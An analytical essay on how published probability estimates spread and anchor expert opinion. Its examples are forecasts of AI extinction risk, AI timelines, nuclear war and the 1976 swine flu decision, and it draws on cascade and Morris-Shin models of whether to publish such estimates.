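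Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that the method relies on teams expecting each other to aim for accuracy, but they may expect each other to choose a famous number instead. Suppose the evidence supports 2%, but everyone remembers a published estimate of 5%. Two teams get perfect scores whether they both say 2% or both say 5%, so a team that expects its rival to say 5% would lose by giving the better answer. The experiment shows that forecasters can agree on the accurate answer when there is evidence to guide them, but it doesn't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about using the method for AI risk.

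The tournament avoided part of this problem by asking for the two answers separately. Someone who believed 20% and expected a median of 3% could report both without penalty. The scoring therefore rewarded people for guessing the consensus, but not for moving their own risk estimates towards it. It also didn't directly reward them for getting those estimates right.

The consensus can still influence readers if they use the scores to decide whom to trust. Participants who were best at predicting others' estimates gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters in the top fifth, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing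 forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The lower estimates might mean that better forecasters are less worried, but high scores might also reflect familiarity with that community.

The way an organiser measures errors could also favour low estimates. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of AI extinction at 20%, another puts it at 0.01%, and each assumes everyone else agrees. The medians they have to predict are 3% and 0.38%. In percentage points, the worried forecaster misses by 17 and about 20, and the unworried one by only 3 and 0.4. As ratios, the worried forecaster is too high by factors of 7 and 53, while the unworried one is too low by factors of 300 and 38. The unworried forecaster therefore does better in percentage points but worse overall in ratios, so a link between low estimates and good scores is persuasive only if it holds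 on both scales.

### What the first answers showed

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did better than members of the public. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy, so the forecasters did not all make exactly the same errors.

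Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, though. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that language models did much better than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The superforecasters were further off. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters also expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, a leak suggested that OpenAI had already spent about $63 million on training GPT-4.

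Averaging the two camps' forecasts could not have removed this error. Forecasters could have made it without copying one another, because they were all working in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, from much the same record of past progress.

### Surveys that researchers answer alone

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at major AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its third survey, from 2023, which had 2,778 respondents, around four times as many as the 2022 survey. Respondents answered separately, with no discussion or feedback about the other answers.

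The researchers gave randomly chosen groups different wordings of some questions to measure how much the wording mattered. One group gave a median of 5% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Another estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so its probability should be no higher, but the median was 10%. Both medians are round numbers that people commonly use, and a fairly small difference in opinion can move a median from one to the other. The means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%.

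Dates were even more sensitive to the wording of the question. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. The two achievements sound nearly the same, but the second question led people to think about jobs one at a time.

The answer format can greatly change people's estimates of risk. In a survey of the public linked to the persuasion tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, and one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the tournament's participants would be less sensitive to format, since experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters were used to probabilities, but nobody had tested them. If experts are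 sensitive too, a shared questionnaire could make their estimates cluster even if they had never met or read the same papers.

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, compared with 17% in 2022. If half of those who replied put the risk at 5% or more, they make up only 7.5% of the people contacted. The true share could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on what the people who didn't reply think. Nothing suggests that either extreme is close to the truth, but people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

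A survey at Harvard University suggests how much estimates depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers to a version of the extinction question from people who had come to hear the subject discussed. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, and the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference from the researchers' answers, though the Harvard question was also worded differently, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

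The median answer to the extinction question was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, although the forecast date for machines that could outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers may have thought that the danger of AI depended little on how fast it progressed. Some may have remembered the published 5%, or chosen it as a convenient small number. A survey can't distinguish these explanations unless it asks respondents where their figures came from.

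The changes in forecast dates are also hard to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether the shift to 2047 was a response to real progress or the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The third survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, so different kinds of researchers may have answered. AI Impacts published a fourth survey in September 2026, and changes between the third and fourth are also ambiguous unless an analyst can separate changes of mind from changes in who replied.

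### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this ambiguity by surveying the same people repeatedly. If the median changes, an analyst can see which panellists changed their estimates and by how much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that this could also help identify the experts who respond best to new evidence.

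Panellists have more opportunity to learn each other's views than respondents to a single survey. The institute publishes results between waves, so panellists can look up the previous wave's median before answering again. They may not read it, so an analyst would need to ask them whether they did.

In results the institute published in June 2026, the median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts, so the two groups' views on timing do not seem to be fixed. However, the two exercises had different participants and definitions, and groups that agree about dates may still disagree about danger. The question is also about the panel's own future opinion, so panellists are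 partly forecasting each other's views.

### What each design can reveal about herding

| Design | What participants can see before answering | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged tournament | No participant's forecast at first, then their own camp's, then the other camp's | How estimates move and narrow after each exchange | What participants had copied before it began |
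| Adversarial collaboration | Their opponents' forecasts and full arguments | Whether long discussion of one subject changes minds | Whether less committed people would behave the same way |
| Private survey | Anything already published | How much the wording alone changes the answers | How many respondents relied on the same sources |
| Standing panel | Anything published, including the panel's earlier results | Which people move towards the previous median | Whether new evidence would have moved them anyway |

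Scott Alexander's reaction to the tournament illustrates how earlier reading can affect answers even in a private survey. After the results came out, Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lowered his estimate of the risk of AI extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He found the arguments he had heard from the tournament weak, but changed his estimate out of respect for the forecasters. If he then filled in a questionnaire alone, his answer would still partly reflect the tournament's median. Alexander recognized this problem and considered acting on the experts' view while keeping his own estimate intact, so that other people would not count the same opinion twice.

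A standing panel is the best place to measure herding, but movement towards the last median is not enough to show it, because some of that movement would happen even if nobody had seen the median. A panellist who would normally say 10% but carelessly typed 30% in the spring will probably give a lower number in the autumn, and one who was carelessly low will probably give a higher one. This is regression to the mean, and it looks very much like herding.

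Organisers could test whether publishing medians draws later estimates towards them by withholding some medians at random. For example, they could ask 20 questions, publish the medians for ten of them, and ask all 20 again six months later. Careless answers and new evidence should affect both sets about equally, so if estimates move further towards the old median on the published questions than on the withheld ones, publication is the likely reason. The questions should ideally be on unrelated subjects, because panellists who could guess withheld medians from the published ones would make the effect look smaller than it is.

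## Case histories of published estimates

The most frequently quoted estimates spread outside any controlled experiment, because anyone could read them and nobody kept a comparison group. Researchers can still trace a particular number from its origin, see who repeated it and check whether they kept its qualifications.

### A questionnaire at a conference

Researchers at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford received an informal questionnaire. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers for the chance of each disaster before 2100.

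| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
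| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | | | 19% |

Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many people answered. Aird, in *Database of existential risk estimates*, found a figure of 13 in the appendix to Beard and colleagues' review. With 13 answers, the median is the seventh-lowest. The respondents were not a random sample of the field, since they had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. Even if they had been, the field's median could easily have been anywhere between their fourth-lowest and fourth-highest answers.

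Missing answers add to the uncertainty. Sandberg and Bostrom left blanks out of the results, but warned that some people might have left a blank because they thought the probability was zero. In such a small group, a few of these blanks could change the median a great deal. The earlier panel of ten experts had a median of 3.5%. If three more people had left the question blank because they saw no risk, counting them as zeros would have lowered the median to 1%.

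Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", listed several biases that might have affected them, and plotted every individual answer. Some people who reused the figures passed on similar warnings. Aird quotes the biosecurity researchers Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who described the estimates as probably "highly subjective and unreliable".

People kept citing the figures anyway. Twelve years after the conference, Aird was willing to bet that most readers of his forum post had seen the survey's extinction estimates. He knew of three articles on the careers advice website 80,000 Hours that cited the survey, and he believed the estimates had contributed to his own change of career. He had come across the survey many times but had never seen most of the other estimates in Beard and colleagues' appendix.

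Beard and colleagues list the survey as five of their 66 sources, apparently because it covers several hazards. A reader who looked up AI, pandemics and extinction in general could find estimates from the same 13 people each time. If those people were unusually pessimistic, all five entries would be too high.

Aird first thought people kept citing the survey because there was so little else to cite, but the appendix showed that there were alternatives. Beard and colleagues suggest another reason, that people seem to respond at least as well to overconfident results from a few "experts" as to a careful survey that reports its uncertainty. People may also have cited the survey because it covered many hazards in one table, which is convenient for a writer who wants to rank them.

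### One philosopher's estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, including one in ten from AI. Soon after the book came out, Aird expected people to repeat these estimates, perhaps for another dozen years, as they had repeated the survey's.

The prediction looks partly right, at least for AI. The participant in the 2022 tournament who suspected others of not wanting to exceed Ord's 10% was giving only a personal impression, but the remark shows that Ord's figure was still circulating among forecasters two years later. His figure may also be among the published estimates behind the cluster near 10% that Kauk found in language models, although 10% is such a common round number that the match is weak evidence. A better check would be to count how often later writers cited Ord's estimate compared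 with others from the same period, and how many of those writers mentioned any alternative.

Ord's total of about 17% is close to the survey's 19%, but it is weak confirmation of that figure because he very probably knew the survey's results. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that had published the survey. The two also differ on individual hazards. Ord's estimate for AI is twice the survey's, while his estimate for nuclear war, one in a thousand, is a tenth of the survey's. Ord's total also includes catastrophes that leave survivors with no prospect of recovery, which the survey's does not.

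Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so his one-in-ten estimate for AI represents a range from about 3% to 30%. "One in ten" is easier to remember than the range, and people associate it with a well-known person. Beard and colleagues observe that people often agree more readily with a known individual's judgement than with a group judgement that includes that individual's view.

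### Whom people follow on AI timelines

Clarke suspected that most stated views about when advanced AI will arrive derived from the views of around ten people. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered a survey asking whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on this question.

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports that the two most common answers were "myself", meaning the respondent's own independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report forecasting when advanced AI would arrive. Each appeared at least twice as often as any of the remaining answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with about twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Weighting first choices more heavily than second and third choices changed the order slightly, but not the overall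 pattern.

Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Someone who deferred to all three was therefore relying on fewer than three independent sources.

The concentration on a few names fits Clarke's suspicion but is weak evidence for it. Anyone could answer the survey, and Clarke and McCaffary doubt that the respondents were representative even of forum users. The survey also did not measure how much people deferred, so someone who copied Cotra's date and someone who moved their own estimate a year towards it would both have given her name.

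The popularity of "myself" as an answer seems to count against Clarke, but people may like to think of themselves as independent. One commenter suggested that the results show whom people *claim* to defer to. A forum user who could not remember their answer later admitted that they might have been too eager to claim a view of their own. They said much of that view came from the people around them, and they thought dates from Cotra and Kokotajlo had influenced it more than they would have liked.

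The survey also recorded only one step in what may be a longer chain of deference. If Ben defers to Carla, and Carla defers to Cotra, Ben's answer makes Carla look like a separate source. A commenter on the results suspected that this had happened, and that respondents deferred to the leading names more than the totals indicated. To test Clarke's idea properly, a researcher would also have to question the people whom respondents named, and follow each chain until it reached someone who gave their own reasons.

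A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* described informally tracing a forecast to its source. In 2018, more than a dozen people said that AI was about to reach a certain level of ability. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had also heard it from others, and eventually traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. If the commenter remembered this correctly, the dozen opinions all came from one well-informed source. Copying had spread a good forecast, but anyone who counted the opinions as independent would have been more confident than the evidence justified.

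### Imitation or a shared reaction to news

Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI far surpasses human ability by about the end of 2027. His co-authors included Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten and Eli Lifland, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety. Someone who consults Kokotajlo, Alexander and Samotsvety separately might therefore hear partly the same view three times.

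If other forecasters brought their dates forward after *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, they might have been following the scenario or reacting to the same new AI models as its authors. Suppose that both readers and non-readers started with a median date for AGI of 2034, and that over the following months readers moved to 2030 and non-readers to 2032. News could explain the two-year shift in both groups. The scenario might explain the readers' additional two years, but people who chose to read it may already have been growing more worried. The comparison could also understate the scenario's influence, because some non-readers would have heard about it from friends.

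The exact dates could also help distinguish news from copying. News should move forecasts earlier by different amounts, while copying might leave an unusual number of them at 2027. When it was published, *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the single most likely year, but its authors' median dates were somewhat later. Forecasters who gave 2027 as their own median might therefore have taken it from the title, though any who were persuaded by the scenario's arguments would not be deferring.

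Nobody can observe what people would have believed if they had never seen a published estimate, so its influence is hard to establish. Aird thinks the 2008 survey influenced his career, but without it he might have found another estimate of about the same size, or the arguments alone might have persuaded him. Famous estimates are also a biased sample. Most of the estimates in Beard and colleagues' appendix were unfamiliar even to Aird, who was collecting such figures, so a history of the well-known ones will exaggerate how much influence a published estimate usually has.

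### "Half of AI researchers"

By 2023, people were repeating the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The claim came from a survey AI Impacts conducted in 2022.

As in the 2023 survey, the group asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI gave a median of 5%, while the group asked about the same outcome through loss of control gave 10%. The second cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Katja Grace (2022), who led the survey, suggested that the difference might be due to which people got which question, since the typical answer was close to the dividing line between 5% and 10%.

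At least half of the second group gave 10% or more, so the claim has a basis. But people who repeated it left out the other group, whose median was half as high. They also shortened "extinction or disempowerment" to "extinction", and attributed the views of the 17% of researchers who replied to researchers in general.

Another question in the survey makes the claim look better supported than it is. Respondents divided 100% probability among five kinds of future, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, they gave an average of 14% to "extremely bad", and nearly half of them gave it 10% or more. But the question gave extinction only as an example of an extremely bad future, so some respondents may have had in mind disasters that humanity survives. AI Impacts also warned against the opposite mistake of taking a median of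 5% to mean that only 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome.

In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so "half" was close to the top of the range. It would be accurate to say that two-fifths to a half of respondents saw at least a 10% risk of extinction or something comparably bad.

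News reports of the 2023 survey introduced another change. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that leading AI scientists saw a 5% chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. The headline presents the median as an estimate the researchers had agreed on, although the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The article also applied the 5% to loss of control, but that figure came from the question about AI in general. The median for loss of control was again 10%. Gizmodo did quote the survey team's warning that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

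Other critics objected to the survey itself. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said the survey should have counted leading AI ethics venues among the top AI venues. She had ignored her own invitation to take part, and suspected that those who replied were more junior or keener to be heard.

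AI Impacts defended the survey in an October 2025 *FAQ*. The *FAQ* points out that four different questions about extinction or similar outcomes produced medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%, and that 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the final page. The completion rate is good evidence against the idea that respondents gave up when they reached the extinction questions. It does not answer Mitchell's point, because about 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted never took part.

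### A nuclear expert replies to forecasters

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the risk that a nuclear strike would kill someone living in London. The group thought the risk was low and advised against evacuating major cities. Peter Scoblic, a specialist in nuclear strategy, wrote a reply for Philip Tetlock's research team with his own estimate of each step in the calculation. The Forecasting Research Institute post containing his reply gives both sets of figures.

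| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Scoblic's figure divided by Samotsvety's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO fight a nuclear war within a year | 0.8% | 1.25% | 1.6 |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| If so, a well-informed resident fails to escape first | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| If so, the resident dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |

Multiplying the steps and spreading the risk evenly over the year gives about 23 deaths per million residents per month on Samotsvety's figures and 370 on Scoblic's, about 16 times as many. Most of the difference comes from the two middle steps, and little from the chance of nuclear war. Scoblic argued that both middle steps depended on whether governments could stop a nuclear war from escalating, which strategists have debated since the start of the Cold War. He thought even odds of a strike on London would be reasonable, but gave a higher estimate.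 He cited the general in charge of US nuclear forces, who said in 2018 that a yearly exercise always ended in global nuclear war.

The two sides disagreed, but their estimates were not fully independent. Both seem to have started from Luisa Rodriguez's published estimate of a 0.38% chance per year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. Samotsvety's forecasters apparently lowered this figure because they thought governments had learned from Cold War near misses. Scoblic raised it to 0.65% because most arms-control agreements between the two countries had collapsed. He then calculated the risk after the invasion separately, using a 5% chance of conventional war and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. He based the 25% on his own judgement and the widely varying answers of nuclear experts he had asked informally.

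Samotsvety's forecasters replied that nobody should take the 0.38% at face value. Rodriguez had combined several people's forecasts by taking their mean, and the geometric mean of odds would have given 0.13%. The choice of pooling rule changed the shared starting point by a factor of three, more than the gap between the two sides' estimates of the chance of nuclear war.

Samotsvety's forecasters also thought that much of their disagreement with Scoblic came from different assumptions about escape. They had in mind readers who were watching events and prepared to leave early, while Scoblic also considered how hard it would be to get out of a city everyone else was trying to leave. After correcting for this, they found that Scoblic's estimate fell within the range of their own members' forecasts. Samotsvety's combined figure alone did not show how much its members disagreed.

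Neither side abandoned its estimate, but both had published their reasoning in steps, so each could see which step caused the difference. A year without nuclear war was 99.2% likely on Samotsvety's figures and 98.75% likely on Scoblic's, so the absence of one in the following year is only weak evidence for one estimate over the other.

### Probabilities that stayed private

American health officials faced a similar problem in 1976, but most refused to give numbers. In February, government scientists identified swine flu in four army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom had died. Experts believed a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people worldwide and half a million in the United States.

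According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), when the government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, officials knew that thirteen soldiers had fallen ill. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. Nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

The advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible, but interviews for the book later showed that they differed widely on how likely it was. Most seem to have privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, while the influenza specialist Edwin Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. If a pandemic had killed as many Americans as the one in 1918, a 2% chance would have meant 10,000 expected deaths and a 20% chance 100,000.

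Officials passed on the agreement without the numbers behind it, describing a pandemic as a strong possibility of unknown probability. According to *Cooper Endorses*, another chapter of the book, David Mathews, the secretary of the health department, reasoned that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, which was enough to justify acting. He thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the government had decided not to spend the money because the chance was only 2% or 5%.

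An adviser who put the probability of a pandemic at 2% and one who put it at 20% could both call it possible, so their agreement hid a tenfold difference in their estimates. The same thing happens in the cascade models when experts can only say "serious" or "minor". The chapter *Reflections* gives a related example, in which one expert may expect a mild pandemic while another thinks a pandemic is unlikely but would be severe. Both can support vaccination without discovering that they disagree.

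Some of the scientists reluctantly wrote down probabilities as a favour to a colleague who was preparing an academic paper, but their answers played no part in the decision. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control, and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to give numbers to Mathews or President Ford. Many doctors and scientists thought it unprofessional to quantify a judgement they could not call scientific, especially in front of laypeople.

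The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the disease never reappeared. Neustadt and Fineberg describe how the programme ran into delays and unforeseen side effects and badly damaged the health authorities' credibility. They argue that Sencer combined two decisions that he should have kept separate. Manufacturers needed to know within weeks whether to start making vaccine, but the government could have waited for a second outbreak before vaccinating the whole population.

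Numerical probabilities might have helped officials see this. When two people give different probabilities, someone is likely to ask why, and their answers may reveal what each is assuming about timing or severity. Neustadt and Fineberg also suggest asking experts what evidence would change their recommendation, a question experts might answer even if they dislike giving probabilities. Neustadt and Fineberg add that influenza specialists had known each other for years and were prone to "group think", so competent scientists from outside the field should check their logic.

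The private figures are uncertain because the advisers recalled them once it was clear that no pandemic had arrived, and hindsight may have lowered them. It is also unclear whether sharing them in March would have changed much. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials, with the 1918 pandemic in mind, would still have launched a programme, though perhaps a smaller and more cautious one.

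## Whether and how to publish the estimates

Officials in 1976 kept their probabilities of a swine flu pandemic private, and publishing them might have led to a better decision. But a published estimate also influences the experts who give theirs later. In some economic models, this influence makes the group less accurate than it would be if nobody published anything.

### Announcements that make a group less accurate

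In the cascade model, a long line of experts whose private evidence is right 70% of the time settles on the right answer about 75% of the time, but a slightly better-informed first speaker can reduce this to 71%. An agency can have the same effect if, before anyone speaks, it publishes a finding that is right 71% of the time, because every expert then repeats it.

Better public information helps people directly, but it also leads them to stop using their own evidence sooner. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this general pattern the principle of countervailing adjustment. They say everyone in this example does worse, which is slightly too strong. The announcement raises the first two experts' accuracy from 70% to 71%, and only those from the third onwards do worse.

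How often an early announcement does harm depends on a small detail of how undecided experts choose. If they toss a coin, only a finding with an accuracy between 70% and 75% makes the group worse. A more accurate finding still starts a cascade, but one that is right more often than the group would be without it. A less accurate finding doesn't outweigh the first expert's own evidence, and it can even help by breaking ties. If undecided experts follow their own evidence instead, the group is right 84% of the time without an announcement, and any early finding less accurate than that does harm.

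The effect of publishing a finding also depends on timing. Weak public evidence can restart learning once a cascade has begun, so a finding that might do harm on the first day could help a year later. An agency could therefore ask experts for their views before it publishes its own. It could also ask for probabilities instead of verdicts, because experts who can report any number will still reveal their evidence by how far they move from the published estimate.

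### Experts who want to match one another

Precise numbers don't solve the problem if experts dislike differing from their colleagues. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who reason correctly and can choose any number, but want to be close both to the truth and to each other's numbers. Each person puts a weight of *r*, between 0 and 1, on matching the others and 1 − *r* on being right.

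Everyone sees a public estimate, *y*, and each person also has a private estimate, *x*. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error. If the public estimate has precision α and each private estimate has precision β, someone who cared only about the truth would give the public estimate a weight of α/(α + β). Morris and Shin show that each person will instead choose:

[α*y* + (1 − *r*)β*x*] / [α + (1 − *r*)β]

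People give the public estimate extra weight because it is both evidence about the truth and a good guide to what others will choose, since everyone has seen it. If the public and private estimates are equally precise and *r* is 0.5, people give the public estimate two-thirds of the weight, although accuracy alone would justify half.

In the model, any gain one person makes by matching others is a loss to someone else, so the group's welfare depends only on how far people's choices are from the truth. The table shows the effect when *r* is 0.75 and the average squared error without a public estimate is 1.

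| Precision of the public estimate compared with a private one | Weight justified by accuracy | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public estimate | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One-eighth | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| One-half | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| Equal | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |

Many readers took this as an argument against transparency, particularly for central banks. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the harmful case is very unusual. Making the public estimate more precise reduces welfare only if:

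α/β < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)

The right-hand side is never more than one-eighth. The harm therefore occurs only if people care more about matching each other than about being right, and the public estimate is less than an eighth as precise as what each person already knows. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any private forecaster.

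In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted this but pointed out that whether to publish is a separate question from how precise to be. Publishing is better than silence only if α is greater than β(2*r* − 1). The public estimate must therefore be more than half as precise as a private one when *r* is 0.75, and more than 90% as precise when *r* is 0.95.

Svensson's reassurance is weaker for catastrophic risk than for monetary policy. The median of a quick survey may well be less informative than the judgement of a specialist who has studied the hazard for years. Experts may also care a lot about matching their colleagues, since no outcome will arrive in time to reward anyone for being right. If so, the model implies that organisers should apply a demanding test before publishing a figure, namely whether it is about as informative as what a typical expert already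 knows. In laboratory versions of the game, however, the precision of the estimates affected people's choices more than the wish to match others did, so the model may exaggerate how much experts overreact to published figures.

Morris and colleagues also considered a case in which one shared error affects everyone's private evidence, as when everyone has absorbed the same flawed conventional wisdom. The central bank can publish either a careful estimate that is partly affected by the same error or a rougher one that is independent of it. In one version, the careful estimate has half the error variance of the rough one, but people who see the careful estimate end up with an average squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.35 for people who see the rough one.

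Both figures are lower than the 0.50 that people would get with no public estimate, so in this example publishing either estimate is better than publishing none. The result reverses if the shared error affects the bank's information only half as much, which Svensson considered more realistic. The careful estimate then reduces the error to 0.20. For catastrophic risk, the example suggests that experts who have all read the same papers may learn more from a rough estimate by outsiders than from another polished summary of their own field.

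*Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) argues that the case against disclosure is considerably stronger if the central bank can also act directly on its information. A government that could reduce a risk itself might similarly gain less from announcing its estimate. But many organisations that estimate existential risk can affect it only by informing others.

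### A full list or a few famous numbers

When Aird published his database of existential risk estimates in 2020, a few estimates were already well known, and people sometimes treated one of them as definitive. He thought a long list was probably better than a few scattered figures, though he found it plausible that having no public estimates would be better still.

In *Database of existential risk estimates*, Aird warned that many of the estimates were little more than quick guesses, that it was often hard to tell what they referred to, and that people who make such estimates tend to be unusually worried about the subject. He still thought the estimates were better than nothing, and better than words such as "plausible". He also hoped that many different numbers would partly cancel out one another's anchoring effects and show readers how much the estimators disagreed.

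Earlier collections of estimates had large gaps. Aird found that Toby Ord's book did not mention many, perhaps most, of the relevant estimates in Beard and colleagues' appendix. The appendix lacked Ord's estimates, possibly because it came out a couple of months before his book. Both left out various figures from informal sources, such as articles on 80,000 Hours. Someone who read only one of them could think they had seen the whole debate.

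The slides for a talk, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, propose similar collections for other hazards, using a database of nuclear risks as the example. They also list ways in which such a database could do harm:

- The estimates may be noisy or biased, so that combining them only gives poor guesses a respectable appearance.
- Readers may pay too much attention to numbers and neglect other kinds of evidence.
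- The numbers may cause anchoring and information cascades.
- The collection may exaggerate agreement, because some estimates aren't independent, or exaggerate disagreement, because some are of low quality.
- It may damage its authors' reputations. Critics could accuse them of naively quantifying science fiction, of implying that nuclear war is unlikely, or of taking cranks seriously.
- It may contain information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm.

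The details of an estimate are more likely to be an information hazard than the overall probability. A 2% estimate for an engineered pandemic would be of little use to an attacker, but a ranking of the methods most likely to succeed could help one. An organiser can often avoid this problem by publishing the overall probability without the ranking.

Low-quality entries are harder to deal with. In a reply to Aird's post, one of his colleagues at the research group Convergence Analysis warned that they could swamp better ones. To exclude them, the compiler would have to judge which estimates are good, and a compiler who shared the field's assumptions might exclude estimates that challenged those assumptions. The slides suggest sorting the estimates into categories, possibly weighting them, and showing several averages and measures of spread. Sorting also prevents readers from averaging figures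 for different outcomes or periods, such as the collapse of civilisation by 2050 and extinction by 2100.

### Whether many anchors cancel out

Aird's hope that anchors will cancel is reasonable if the authors' mistakes are independent. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% risk, and ten authors publish one estimate each. Five estimates are three times too high, at 6%, and five are three times too low, at about 0.7%. A reader who sees only one estimate will anchor on a number that is wrong by a factor of three. But the geometric mean of all ten is 2%, so a reader who gives them equal attention is pulled towards the right answer.

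Now suppose all ten authors also relied on an early paper that made the risk look five times too high. Their estimates become 30% and 3.3%, with a geometric mean of 10%. Averaging still cancels their separate errors, but not the one they share. A reader who had seen only one of the lower estimates would have anchored on 3.3%, which is much closer to the truth than the full list's 10%.

The reader can't detect the shared error from the spread, because the highest estimate is nine times the lowest in both cases. A long list may also make the reader more confident, because an average of ten estimates looks more reliable than a single guess, although all ten contain the same fivefold error as that guess.

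Worry about the subject could also be a source of shared error. If most people who publish estimates do so because the risk alarms them, adding more of their estimates will not correct that error. A compiler would need to get estimates from people who have never published one, including some who consider the subject unimportant.

The list can still reveal disagreement even if its anchors don't cancel out. Someone who has heard only "one in ten" learns something important by seeing that other serious estimates are a hundred times lower. Close agreement is a less reliable signal, because it could come from shared sources. Compilers could help by recording which earlier estimates each author had read and grouping estimates that rest on the same survey or argument. In laboratory experiments, people corrected for overlap between sources much better when there was little of it and someone pointed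 it out.

### Numbers that become headlines

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge publishes Beard and colleagues' original collection of estimates with later additions, but advises caution about using them in a highly public context. Although CSER thinks ordinary people can engage with the estimates productively, it is concerned that other communicators can easily sensationalise the numbers, even after responsible coverage.

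CSER also tells researchers not to repeat estimates as facts or combine them without checking how they interact. It distinguishes between a hazard, which could cause harm, a vulnerability to that harm, and the exposure that connects them. For example, researchers might estimate a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century and a 2% chance that such a war would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. The chance of both is then 0.1%. A journalist looking for a figure for "nuclear risk" could find any of the three, and the largest is 50 times the smallest.

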